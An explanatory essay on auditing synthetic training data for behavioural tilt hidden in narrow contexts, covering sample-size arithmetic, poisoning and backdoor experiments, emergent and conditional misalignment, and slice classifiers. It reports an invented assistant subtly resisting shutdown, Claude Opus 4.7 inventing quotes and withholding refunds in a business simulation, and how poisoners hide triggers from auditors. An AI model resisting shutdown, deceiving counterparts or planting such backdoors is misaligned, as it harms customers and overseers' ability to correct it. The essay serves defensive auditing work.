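# Auditing synthetic training data for hidden behavioural tilt: fixed lists of contexts or open search

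## How a dataset average hides a tilt in one context

Synthetic training data are examples that an AI model has wholly or partly written to train another model or a later version of itself. The model that writes them is called the generator. Anthropic described this practice in January 2026, when it published a new constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Claude writes conversations to which the constitution might apply, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on all of these.

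Synthetic training data teach dispositions, which are tendencies in how a model responds, such as deferring to human correction or flattering the user. A generator may pass on dispositions that nobody asked for. A dataset has a tilt if, as a whole, it leans further towards a disposition than comparable clean data. Tilt depends on how often and how strongly the disposition appears across many examples, any one of which could also appear in clean data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) therefore separates predicting what unintended behaviour a whole dataset will cause from identifying the individual examples that contribute to it. It stated in February 2026 that neither the leading models of the time nor human annotators could effectively spot such signals in training data.

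Suppose a company uses a generator to write 100,000 conversations for training an office assistant. Nearly all of them are about everyday tasks such as code, travel plans and invoices, but in 1,000 of them someone wants to shut an AI system down or change how it works. An example's context is the kind of situation it is about, and examples that share a context form a slice of the dataset, so these 1,000 conversations are the shutdown slice. In every one of them the assistant agrees to stop. Its only fault is that it asks whether the operator is sure, or suggests finishing the current job first, a little too often. A good assistant does sometimes ask, so a reviewer would reasonably pass each of these replies.

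An audit checks a dataset for tilt, ideally before anyone trains on it. The auditor of this dataset could list contexts beforehand, such as human oversight, deception, and political or institutional power, and then test those slices. Or the auditor could run an open search, in which an algorithm or a reader looks for slices that seem unusual. Testing the listed contexts would find the tilt in the shutdown slice. If the generator had put the same reluctance into conversations about invoices instead, those tests would have missed it, and finding it would have taken an open search or a list that happened to include invoices. A tilt in one context matters because a model can learn to misbehave there while behaving well everywhere else, a pattern known as conditional misalignment.

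### The basic test

The measurement is the same however the auditor chooses slices. The auditor scores each example for a disposition, averages the scores, and compares the result with the average in reference data, which the auditor believes to be free of the tilt. Suppose a grading model scores every reply in the invented dataset from 0 to 10 for deference to human correction, and replies in the reference data average 6.

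The score would mean very little without the reference data. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about words. A language model that repeats a technical term may simply need it, and reassurance can suit a painful disclosure, so a phrase's raw frequency does not show that the model has a tic. The phrase has to be unusually frequent compared with text that has a similar purpose and audience. Shutdown conversations should likewise be compared with other shutdown conversations. If assistants in clean data defer more readily over an invoice than over a shutdown, comparing the shutdown slice with the general average would show a difference even without a tilt.

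Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, ran a version of the test on real training data. They drew documents from the datasets behind several open models, had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and compared the shares. In one set of example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3, they labelled 2.27% of 144,927 documents left-leaning and 0.36% right-leaning, a ratio of about 6.3 to 1. In the much larger set of text OLMo 3 first trained on, the ratio was about 1.8 to 1.

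Their labels also show roughly how much error the scoring step adds. On news articles that people had labelled, the pair of models found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents, it found 81% and 89%. An error that affects the audited and reference data equally does limited harm, because both averages move together. It does more harm when the two sets differ in genre, because the grader may be stricter on one and the difference will look like tilt.

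Even with a perfect grader, averages vary from sample to sample, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce. That depends on the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the SD in the invented dataset is 2 points, and the shutdown slice averages 5 while the reference average is 6, the shift is 1 point, or 0.5 SD. Expressing shifts in SDs lets the auditor compare graders that use different scales.

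Two probabilities then determine how much data the test needs. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm, which means flagging a slice that has no tilt. The power is the probability of detecting a tilt of a given size. *Principles of sample size calculation* (Gogtay, 2010), a short guide for medical researchers, gives the customary values as 5% for the significance level and 80% or 90% for the power.

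The formula for the number of rows follows in a few steps. The average of n independent scores itself varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 1/√n when the scores are in SD units. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the sample average lies more than 1.96 of these units from the reference average. If the true shift sat exactly on that line, half of all samples would fall short of it. For 80% of samples to cross the line, the true shift has to lie another 0.84 units beyond it. So a shift of d SDs must equal (1.96 + 0.84)/√n, and solving for n gives

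n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 7.84 / d².

Gogtay's example is a doctor who wants to know whether the average heart rate of patients with a certain injury differs by 6 beats per minute from the healthy 72, where rates vary with an SD of 9.1. The formula gives a sample size of about 18 patients. Because the required number varies with the inverse square of the shift, the doctor needs four times as many patients to detect a shift half as large.

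### The dilution formula

Let p be the slice's share of the data and d the shift inside it, and let the rest of the data match the reference. The overall average is the reference average plus p times d from the slice, plus nothing from the remaining 1 − p. Hence

overall shift = slice's share of the data × shift inside the slice.

In the invented dataset, the average falls by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 SD, from 6.00 to 5.99 on the grader's scale. Detecting that shift at the usual error rates takes 7.84 / 0.005², or about 314,000 rows. The dataset has only 100,000, and scoring all of them would give a power of about 35%. Within the slice, the shift is 0.5 SD, and 32 rows are enough to detect it.

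The gap between those two numbers depends only on the slice's share. Since the overall shift shrinks in proportion to p, the number of rows grows with 1/p². For a shift of 0.5 SD inside the slice:

| Slice's share of the data | Overall shift | Rows needed from the whole dataset | Multiple of the rows needed from the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 SD | 32 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.125 SD | 502 | 16 |
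| 10% | 0.05 SD | 3,136 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.025 SD | 12,544 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.005 SD | 313,600 | 10,000 |

This arithmetic is well known in other fields. In online experiments where many users in the test group never reach the feature under test, the standard remedy, described in *Zero to Hero* (2021), is to estimate the effect among the users who did reach it and multiply by their share to get the effect on everyone. Drug trials face the same problem when a treatment works only in patients with a certain biological marker. According to guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, if a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug does nothing for the others, a trial open to all needs 16 times as many patients as a trial of marker-positive patients alone. If the drug works half as well in the others, the multiple drops to 2.6. Likewise, a tilt that spills over from its main context into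 the rest of the dataset is much easier to see in the average than one confined to that context.

The FDA's figures assume that doctors sort patients without error, but an auditor who missorts rows can lose some of the saving in sample size. If only half of the rows that a classifier puts in the shutdown slice are really about shutdowns, the shift in the sorted rows is 0.25 SD and the test needs 126 rows instead of 32, which is still a small sample. An auditor who draws rows at random also has to sort about 3,200 of them by context to find 32 from the slice. The figure of 32 assumes that the reference average is known. If the auditor has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, each side needs about 63 rows, so someone must also supply 63 clean shutdown conversations. All these counts assume that rows are independent. If a generator reuses a handful of templates, its rows repeat one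 another, and a thousand of them may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent rows.

The political labels from Ceron and colleagues show dilution in real data. If a left-leaning document scores 1, a right-leaning one −1 and a neutral one 0, their counts give an average of 0.019 for the fine-tuning set and 0.017 for the original training text. Among only the documents that lean either way, the averages are 0.73 and 0.28. The overall averages are nearly equal because the fine-tuning set's leaning documents are far more lopsided but make up a smaller share of the set, 2.6% against 6.0%. The comparison among leaning documents is somewhat rough, because Ceron and colleagues count centrist political texts as neutral, which excludes them from it.

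Tilts in different slices can cancel completely in the dataset average. The overall shift is the sum of each slice's shift multiplied by its share of the data, so shifts in opposite directions offset each other. If a generator made the assistant too reluctant in 1% of conversations and too submissive by the same amount in another 1%, the average would not change. No number of rows would then reveal the tilts in the average, but about 32 rows from either slice would still reveal that slice's tilt.

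### The goblins in ChatGPT

A tilt of this kind appeared in one of the world's most widely used AI products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains why the company's models had taken to mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer looked harmless, even charming, so nobody reading single answers had reason to object.

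In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not look into it further for some months.

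Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked them to one context, the "Nerdy" personality that users could choose in ChatGPT. This option instructed the model to be a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other responses combined (66.7/2.5 against 33.3/97.5). PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky and 64% for the default personality, and fell for Efficient and Professional.

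From there OpenAI could trace the cause to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with creature words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. As mentions of creatures rose under the Nerdy instruction, the habit also spread to samples without it, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion.

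All these rates measure the models' output rather than their training data. OpenAI later searched the supervised fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, the example answers that model learned from, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a style, the model's answers start to include the tic, and some of those answers become training examples for the next round. By then OpenAI had begun to train GPT-5.5, so the finding came too late for that model.

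The goblins were also easier to catch than the reluctance in the invented dataset. When 2.5% of the data uses a word at 78 times the normal rate, the word's overall rate roughly triples, which anyone who thinks to count the word can see in the average. A shift of half an SD in 1% of the data is too small to see in the average.

Testing in the wrong context can miss even a strong habit. Just before OpenAI published its explanation, a tester spent about an hour trying to get the GPT models to mention goblins with short single questions, and reported the results in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Asked for a creature beginning with G, for a favourite word beginning with g and ending in n, and for topics in a chat about fantasy, GPT-5.5 never used the word in sixty runs. The tester took this as evidence against the idea that the goblins came from training on human feedback, since such an effect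 should have appeared in plain questions, and leaned towards a quirk of coding personas instead. A commenter soon linked to OpenAI's account, which attributed the goblins to a training reward.

### Fixing contexts and fixing dispositions

An auditor's list can fix which contexts to examine, which dispositions to score, or both. In the goblin case, the researcher chose two words to count, and the analysis identified the context. The list of words was incomplete, as OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same pattern, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

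An audit of the invented dataset can choose the right context or the right disposition and still miss the tilt. Suppose the assistant in the shutdown slice defers exactly as it should, but flatters the operator while doing so. An auditor who lists the shutdown context but scores it only for deference will find nothing. One who scores the whole dataset for flattery will see an average that has barely moved. To catch this tilt, the auditor must either score the shutdown slice for flattery or leave one of the two choices open. The auditor could keep the list of contexts and have a reader describe anything odd in each slice, or keep the flattery score and have an algorithm search for groups of rows where it is high.

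Some audits fix neither the contexts nor the behaviours in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for instance, tells its auditing model that it is not restricted to a predefined list of behaviours and should also report any cue in the users' messages that occurs together with odd answers. By contrast, an audit with a closed list of 20 contexts and 5 dispositions consists of exactly 100 tests. The auditor can count these before starting and needs to correct the significance level for them, because every additional test is another chance of a false alarm.

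## How tilt gathers in narrow contexts and what models learn from it

Tilt ends up in one context when its cause operates only there. A generator may have a habit in only one kind of conversation, as ChatGPT's models had with goblins under the Nerdy personality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports tests run before the model's release in May, describes a more serious habit. On contested political questions, the model's answers can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the question. If a company used such a model to write training conversations in a dozen languages, the conversations in each language could lean a different way, and the leanings could cancel out in the average.

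Assembling a dataset from separately made parts can have the same result. Internal teams and outside suppliers each contribute data for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and their formats often differ. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can then learn false connections between one supplier's faults and that supplier's format. A similar problem could arise when a developer trains separate specialist models, say for code and for customer service, and then trains one general model on all their output. If one specialist has an unwanted trait, the general model may show it only in that specialist's field. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Homeopathic Learning* but have not tested it.

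### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents (other AI systems that try to exploit it). Anthropic then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

The difference was visible in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In a version with competing players, Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other parties when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. Andon Labs found no clear misconduct of this kind in Opus 4.8, but it also earned less. Opus 4.8 finished the single-player game with $2,992 or $5,787, depending on its effort setting, compared with $10,937 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7 at the same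 settings. It fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

The removal may also have caused problems outside business. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, suggests that it made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's figures support this only in part. When the models operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. In web browsing, attacks succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 78.3% against Opus 4.7, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put it at a disadvantage.

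Two releases differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the dishonesty came from the business training. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the later Opus 5 had again invented competitors' quotes in Andon's simulation. Newer business training may have had the same side effect, or a strong profit target may produce the behaviour without such training.

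Either way, this case is hard for an auditor with a fixed list, which may have no obvious place for haggling with suppliers. The training was about commerce but had dishonesty as a side effect, so the auditor would have had to score negotiations for honesty to catch the problem before training.

### Why a poisoner concentrates

A poisoner can produce the same concentration on purpose with few examples. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue switches on, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. If 250 of the 100,000 conversations in the invented office dataset carried a tilt of one standard deviation, an auditor would need about 1.25 million rows to detect it in the dataset average.

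In some attacks on language models, poisoners also add examples that contain just part of the cue, paired with normal answers, so that the model misbehaves only when the whole cue is present. A poisoner who knows which contexts the auditor checks will pick one the auditor doesn't check.

### Fish recipes and insecure code

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to coding requests that contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers proposed mixing in plenty of good data as a remedy. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether adding good data removes the misbehaviour or confines it to one context.

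In one experiment, researchers used a generator to write recipes. Recipes for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and recipes for other dishes were safe. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of a training set. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these mixtures, then asked each model eight open questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that referred to fish or the sea.

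After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the three questions that the paper highlights. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when a user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when a user was choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. It did as well as before fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions for any mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even at 10% harmful recipes.

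None of the test questions asked for a recipe. The context the model had learned was wider than the slice that caused the behaviour and included boats, fishermen and the shipping trade. A tester who knew the fish recipes were bad, and so asked only for more of them, would have missed most of that context.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers asked the same kind of open questions with and without a coding system prompt, which was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

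| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% would lower a dataset-wide average of insecurity by more than three quarters, but it lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the coding prompt by about a tenth. Models still showed some misalignment under that prompt when 5% of the code was insecure.

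Dubiński and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of fine-tuning. It can shift the model's behaviour everywhere, and it can tie a behaviour to particular features of the prompt. Fine-tuning on insecure code alone does both. In the original experiments, GPT-4o's rate was 20% on plain questions and 65% on questions made to resemble coding. Good conversations about other subjects counteract the general shift because they show the model behaving well on ordinary prompts, but they contain no code, so they do little against a behaviour tied to code.

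Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate fell to about 0.4% under the coding prompt and was near zero without it. The remaining cases were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so an average over questions can hide a problem much as an average over a dataset does.

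A careful review would catch poisonous recipes, but another dataset in the same paper comes closer to a tilt. It mixes 3,000 harmless examples with 90 in which the assistant answers questions as Hitler might have, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Such an answer can be innocent on its own. All 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format, and GPT-4.1 learned to connect the persona with that format. When asked to give its name in that format, it included "Hitler" in 31% of its answers.

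The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the odd behaviour look requested. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing largely suppressed the persona in nine of ten models when no system prompt was present. Putting the instruction back at test time raised the persona's rate to nearly 100%. A system prompt with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates, and a fixed list of contexts would probably not include that prompt. However, the rates varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt gave a much cleaner result.

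### Clean examples that strengthen the effect

In all these mixtures the bad data had an effect on its own, and clean data limited where that effect appeared. But in November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that had almost no effect alone and a clear one when mixed with clean examples. They named this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

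In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so no German word could enter the data. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

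The poisoned lists made up less than 5% of that mixture. Adding the other data made them harder to detect in any average and gave them an effect they did not have on their own.

Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4.0%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero for all-clean and all-poisoned sets and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison. An independent repeat reached only 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked with 35% poison, so the exact height of the curve is uncertain. Removing the names from every prompt brought the rate to 0% in all nine settings tested.

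How a teacher model can pass on German through numbers is a puzzle of its own, known as subliminal learning. It requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Homeopathic learning does not, since Clarke and colleagues also found it where no teacher was involved:

| Poisoned examples | Effect measured | Poison only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | German replies to Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
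| Outdated bird names from a book of 1838 | 19th-century persona towards Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule, with an inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. The bird figures are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. In a sister experiment, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and only 55.5% clearly were.

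The misalignment row matters most for safety but shows the smallest effect. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the inoculation prompt, so the 6.7% after training on poison alone looks almost harmless. The rate reached 15.7% with a training set of the same size that contained only a fifth as much poison. Under a normal assistant prompt the rate was 4.5%. These figures are each run's peak during training, so both results somewhat overstate how misaligned the finished models were.

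The kind of clean data mattered. In the misalignment experiment, the original clean examples were the model's own honest answers to the same sort of task. Replacing them with Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with school maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. In the German experiment, general instructions alone had no effect, but some German replies remained when half of the clean number lists were kept.

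### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. They treat the trait in a response as the sum of a contribution t from the task, here continuing a list of numbers, and a contribution m from the trigger, here the name Michael. A value of 1 represents the full trait.

A poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so t + m should equal 1. A clean example contains only the task and lacks the trait, so t should equal 0. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the regression chooses the t and m that make this sum as small as possible:

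P(1 − t − m)² + C t² + a t² + c m².

The first two terms are the errors on the poisoned and clean examples. The last two are the penalty, which keeps the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. A network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name, so attaching a trait to the task takes a smaller change. They set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration.

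With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the data determine only the sum of t and m, and the penalty determines how that sum is divided. Since c is 30 times a, the best solution makes t 30 times as large as m, which gives t = 0.96 and m = 0.03. An everyday question to the student mentions Michael but does not ask for numbers, so only m applies and the student shows 3% of the trait.

Now add 5,000 clean examples. Any weight on the task produces an error on each of them, so the coefficient of t² rises from 50 to 5,050. Attaching the trait to the name has become the cheaper solution, and m rises to 0.63. Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives the general formula:

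m = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + C)).

| Clean examples added to 5,000 poisoned ones | Contribution of the task (t) | Contribution of the name (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The formula accounts for two other findings. However many clean examples there are, m cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/P), which is 0.21 for 400 poisoned examples. Qwen3-8B gave no German replies with 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, and started to give them at 500. Clarke and colleagues multiply C by a similarity score between 0 and 1 to allow for clean data that resembles the poison less closely. Unrelated data scores 0, which leaves m at 0.03.

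The match between 0.76 and the observed 72% is weak evidence for the regression, because the constants are illustrative and m is an amount of the trait, not a rate of replies. Measurements inside the network are better evidence, because they show the change the regression predicts, from a weak general effect to a strong specific one. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, prompts shifted the internal state slightly in the direction that corresponds to German, whether they mentioned Michael (100 units) or another name (51). In a student trained on the mixture, Michael's name shifted it 600 units in that direction, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to that direction.

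According to the formula, poisoned data alone should never work, but Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The regression also leaves out some effects of the training algorithm. Gemma never learned the German habit when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser.

### Testing a suspect slice inside the full mixture

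To test a suspect slice of data, an auditor might fine-tune a small model on it alone, but this can understate the danger. Clarke and colleagues found that the rule-gaming answers looked nearly harmless when a model was trained on them alone, but more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers when they were part of the mixture.

The same test can also mislead about where the danger is. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions misaligned. When the researchers attached an inoculation prompt to the advice and added 30,000 ordinary instructions, the rate was about 50% under that prompt and about 4% elsewhere.

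So the auditor should also test the slice inside the full dataset. In the invented example, the auditor would fine-tune one copy of the model on all 100,000 conversations and another on the same dataset with the 1,000 suspect shutdown conversations replaced by clean ones. Deleting the 1,000 would make a worse comparison, because the models would also differ in whether they had seen any shutdown requests. The auditor then asks both models to stop or change course, in varied wording and settings, and also asks them ordinary office questions. If the models differ only in how they respond to the shutdown requests, that difference is a conditional effect of the tilt.

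Shrinking the dataset to save money can spoil this test. In the German experiment, a share of poisoned lists that worked in a large training set could fail completely in a small one. A 5% sample of the mixture that produced 72% German replies would contain only about 250 poisoned lists. Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, also matters. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced no German replies, while some runs with batches of 128 or 256 did. A test run should therefore copy the real training settings as closely as possible.

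How often these effects occur in commercial training is unknown. Both teams, which share two members, built their datasets to produce an effect and used fairly small fine-tuning runs. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues worked with two small models and mostly trained a small set of added weights. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, all nine runs learned the German habit, but six later lost it. Dubiński and colleagues used larger models but did not test full reinforcement learning. Much of their data was also far more harmful than a slight reluctance to shut down, so their rates don't show how strongly a mild tilt would affect a model.

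The test also requires many training runs. One model trained on the full dataset can serve every comparison, but each suspect slice needs another model trained without that slice's tilt. Twenty suspect slices would take 21 training runs, or 63 if the auditor does each run three times to allow for variation between runs.

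## Checking a list of contexts fixed in advance

Scoring rows takes far less compute than training 21 models, so an auditor can score first and train models only for slices that look suspicious. One entry on a fixed list might be "the AI is asked to accept shutdown or correction", which covers 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the invented office dataset.

### Where the entries come from

Some lists are based on the severity of harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which helps providers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that signatories have to consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission, the chapter with this list is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic also used severity to choose the seven hard constraints in its constitution,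 things Claude must never do.

The constitution's hard constraints are a poor source of slices for tilt, because they concern flagrant acts and a tilt consists of mild ones. Its list of "broadly safe" behaviours is more useful. It includes not undermining legitimate overseers' ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, which is almost the definition of the shutdown slice.

An auditor can also take entries from other developers' standards. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes harm caused by the assistant's own errors from harm caused by following a user's instructions. An auditor would look for harm from errors in conversations where the assistant acts on its own, and for harm from following instructions in conversations where users ask for something dangerous. Some parts of a standard cannot become slices. For example, OpenAI promises never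 to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but an auditor cannot tell from training conversations whether the company keeps that promise.

Past incidents are a third source. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model tests another in simulated scenarios, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. It describes how the team brainstorms widely, drawing on real incidents and other research, then tries drafts on a few models and rewrites them after reading the transcripts. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers read individual sessions and identified two patterns, overselling unfinished work and weakening a user's review of it. They then wrote a rubric and validated a grading model to count similar cases.

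Oversight, deception and political or institutional power appear in both the EU's list and Anthropic's:

| Context | *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Claude should not undermine correction, retraining or shutdown |
| Deception | Models deceive or manipulate people | Claude should not deceive those it works for |
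| Political or institutional power | Concentration of power, as an example of a risk to consider | Claude should not help anyone gain power illegitimately |

Faults in these areas are especially dangerous because they make other faults harder to correct. Anthropic accepts that training may give a model flawed values without anyone noticing, and people can correct those values only if the model does not prevent it. A deceptive model hides the evidence they would need. Anthropic also argues that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could do that work instead.

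### Defining the slice and finding its rows

The auditor first writes a definition that someone else could apply. For the shutdown slice, it might be: "A person responsible for an AI system asks it to stop, pause, hand over its work or change how it behaves." The definition should also settle likely borderline cases. Requests to shut down a laptop and general questions about AI safety are both outside the slice.

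A classifier then applies the definition to every row. Its input should be only the user's message. If the reply were also included, the classifier might detect a shutdown request more easily when the assistant objected to it, and the slice would then contain too many reluctant replies.

Until recently, most slices came from simple rules such as text length or keywords. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, which builds a slice from a phrase the user writes. It turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question. A large model can improve the question and answer it for eight sample rows, which serve as worked examples. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every row in the dataset.

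Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices for which they knew the correct rows. They measured precision, the share of selected rows that belong to the slice, and recall, the share of the slice's rows that SemSlicer selected. They combined the two into an F1 score, which is low if either is low. The best setup, in which a person helped write the question, had an average F1 of 75.9%.

Rare slices were much harder. In a set of online comments where each slice made up between 0.5% and 2.9% of the data, average F1 ranged from 42% to 59% depending on the setup. The shutdown slice, at 1%, falls within that size range. Some selections counted as errors may have been correct. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently selected by mistake and argued that 24 did belong, because the human labellers had overlooked indirect references, such as "scripture" for Christians.

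Keyword searches did far worse. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found 5.9% of the texts about location. After inspecting 30% of those texts, the researchers wrote a longer search pattern, which found 65% of them.

Imperfect slices can still help find where a model underperforms. On seven of the 26 slices, a model performed significantly worse than on its dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm. Some of these gaps were large, up to 22 percentage points, so the result does not show that such slices would reveal a slight tilt.

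Database researchers have since developed "semantic filters", which select rows by a plain-language condition and let the user set an accuracy target. Typically, a model that needs little compute scores every row, and one that needs more decides the uncertain cases. In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) tested a filter on three collections of 10,000 documents with a 90% accuracy target. It ran 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier method and met the target on 95% of queries. *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (November 2026) posed the task in much the same way.

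These filters measure accuracy against the expensive model's answers, so 90% accuracy means 90% agreement with that model. If that model misapplies the definition, the accuracy figure won't show the error. An accuracy target also guarantees little when the slice is rare. A filter that answered "no" to all 100,000 conversations would be 99% accurate but would find no shutdown requests. An auditor needs separate targets for precision and recall, such as those in *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (2025), which matches pairs of texts.

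Some shortcuts could miss all of a rare slice of the data. Kim and colleagues describe one method that groups similar documents, labels a few from each group and, if these mostly agree, gives the whole group the majority label. This method could miss a few shutdown requests in a large group of documents about office software.

### What classification errors cost

Wrongly selected rows dilute a slice's tilt. If they have no tilt themselves,

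shift in the selected rows = precision × shift inside the true slice.

With a precision of 60%, a shift of 0.5 SD looks like 0.3 SD, so the number of rows needed grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8, from 32 to 88.

Low precision is hard to avoid when a slice is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are about shutdown, and a classifier finds 80% of them while wrongly selecting only 1% of the others. It selects 800 correct rows and 990 incorrect ones, so its precision is about 45%. To reach 60% precision at the same recall, it could wrongly select only about 0.5% of the others.

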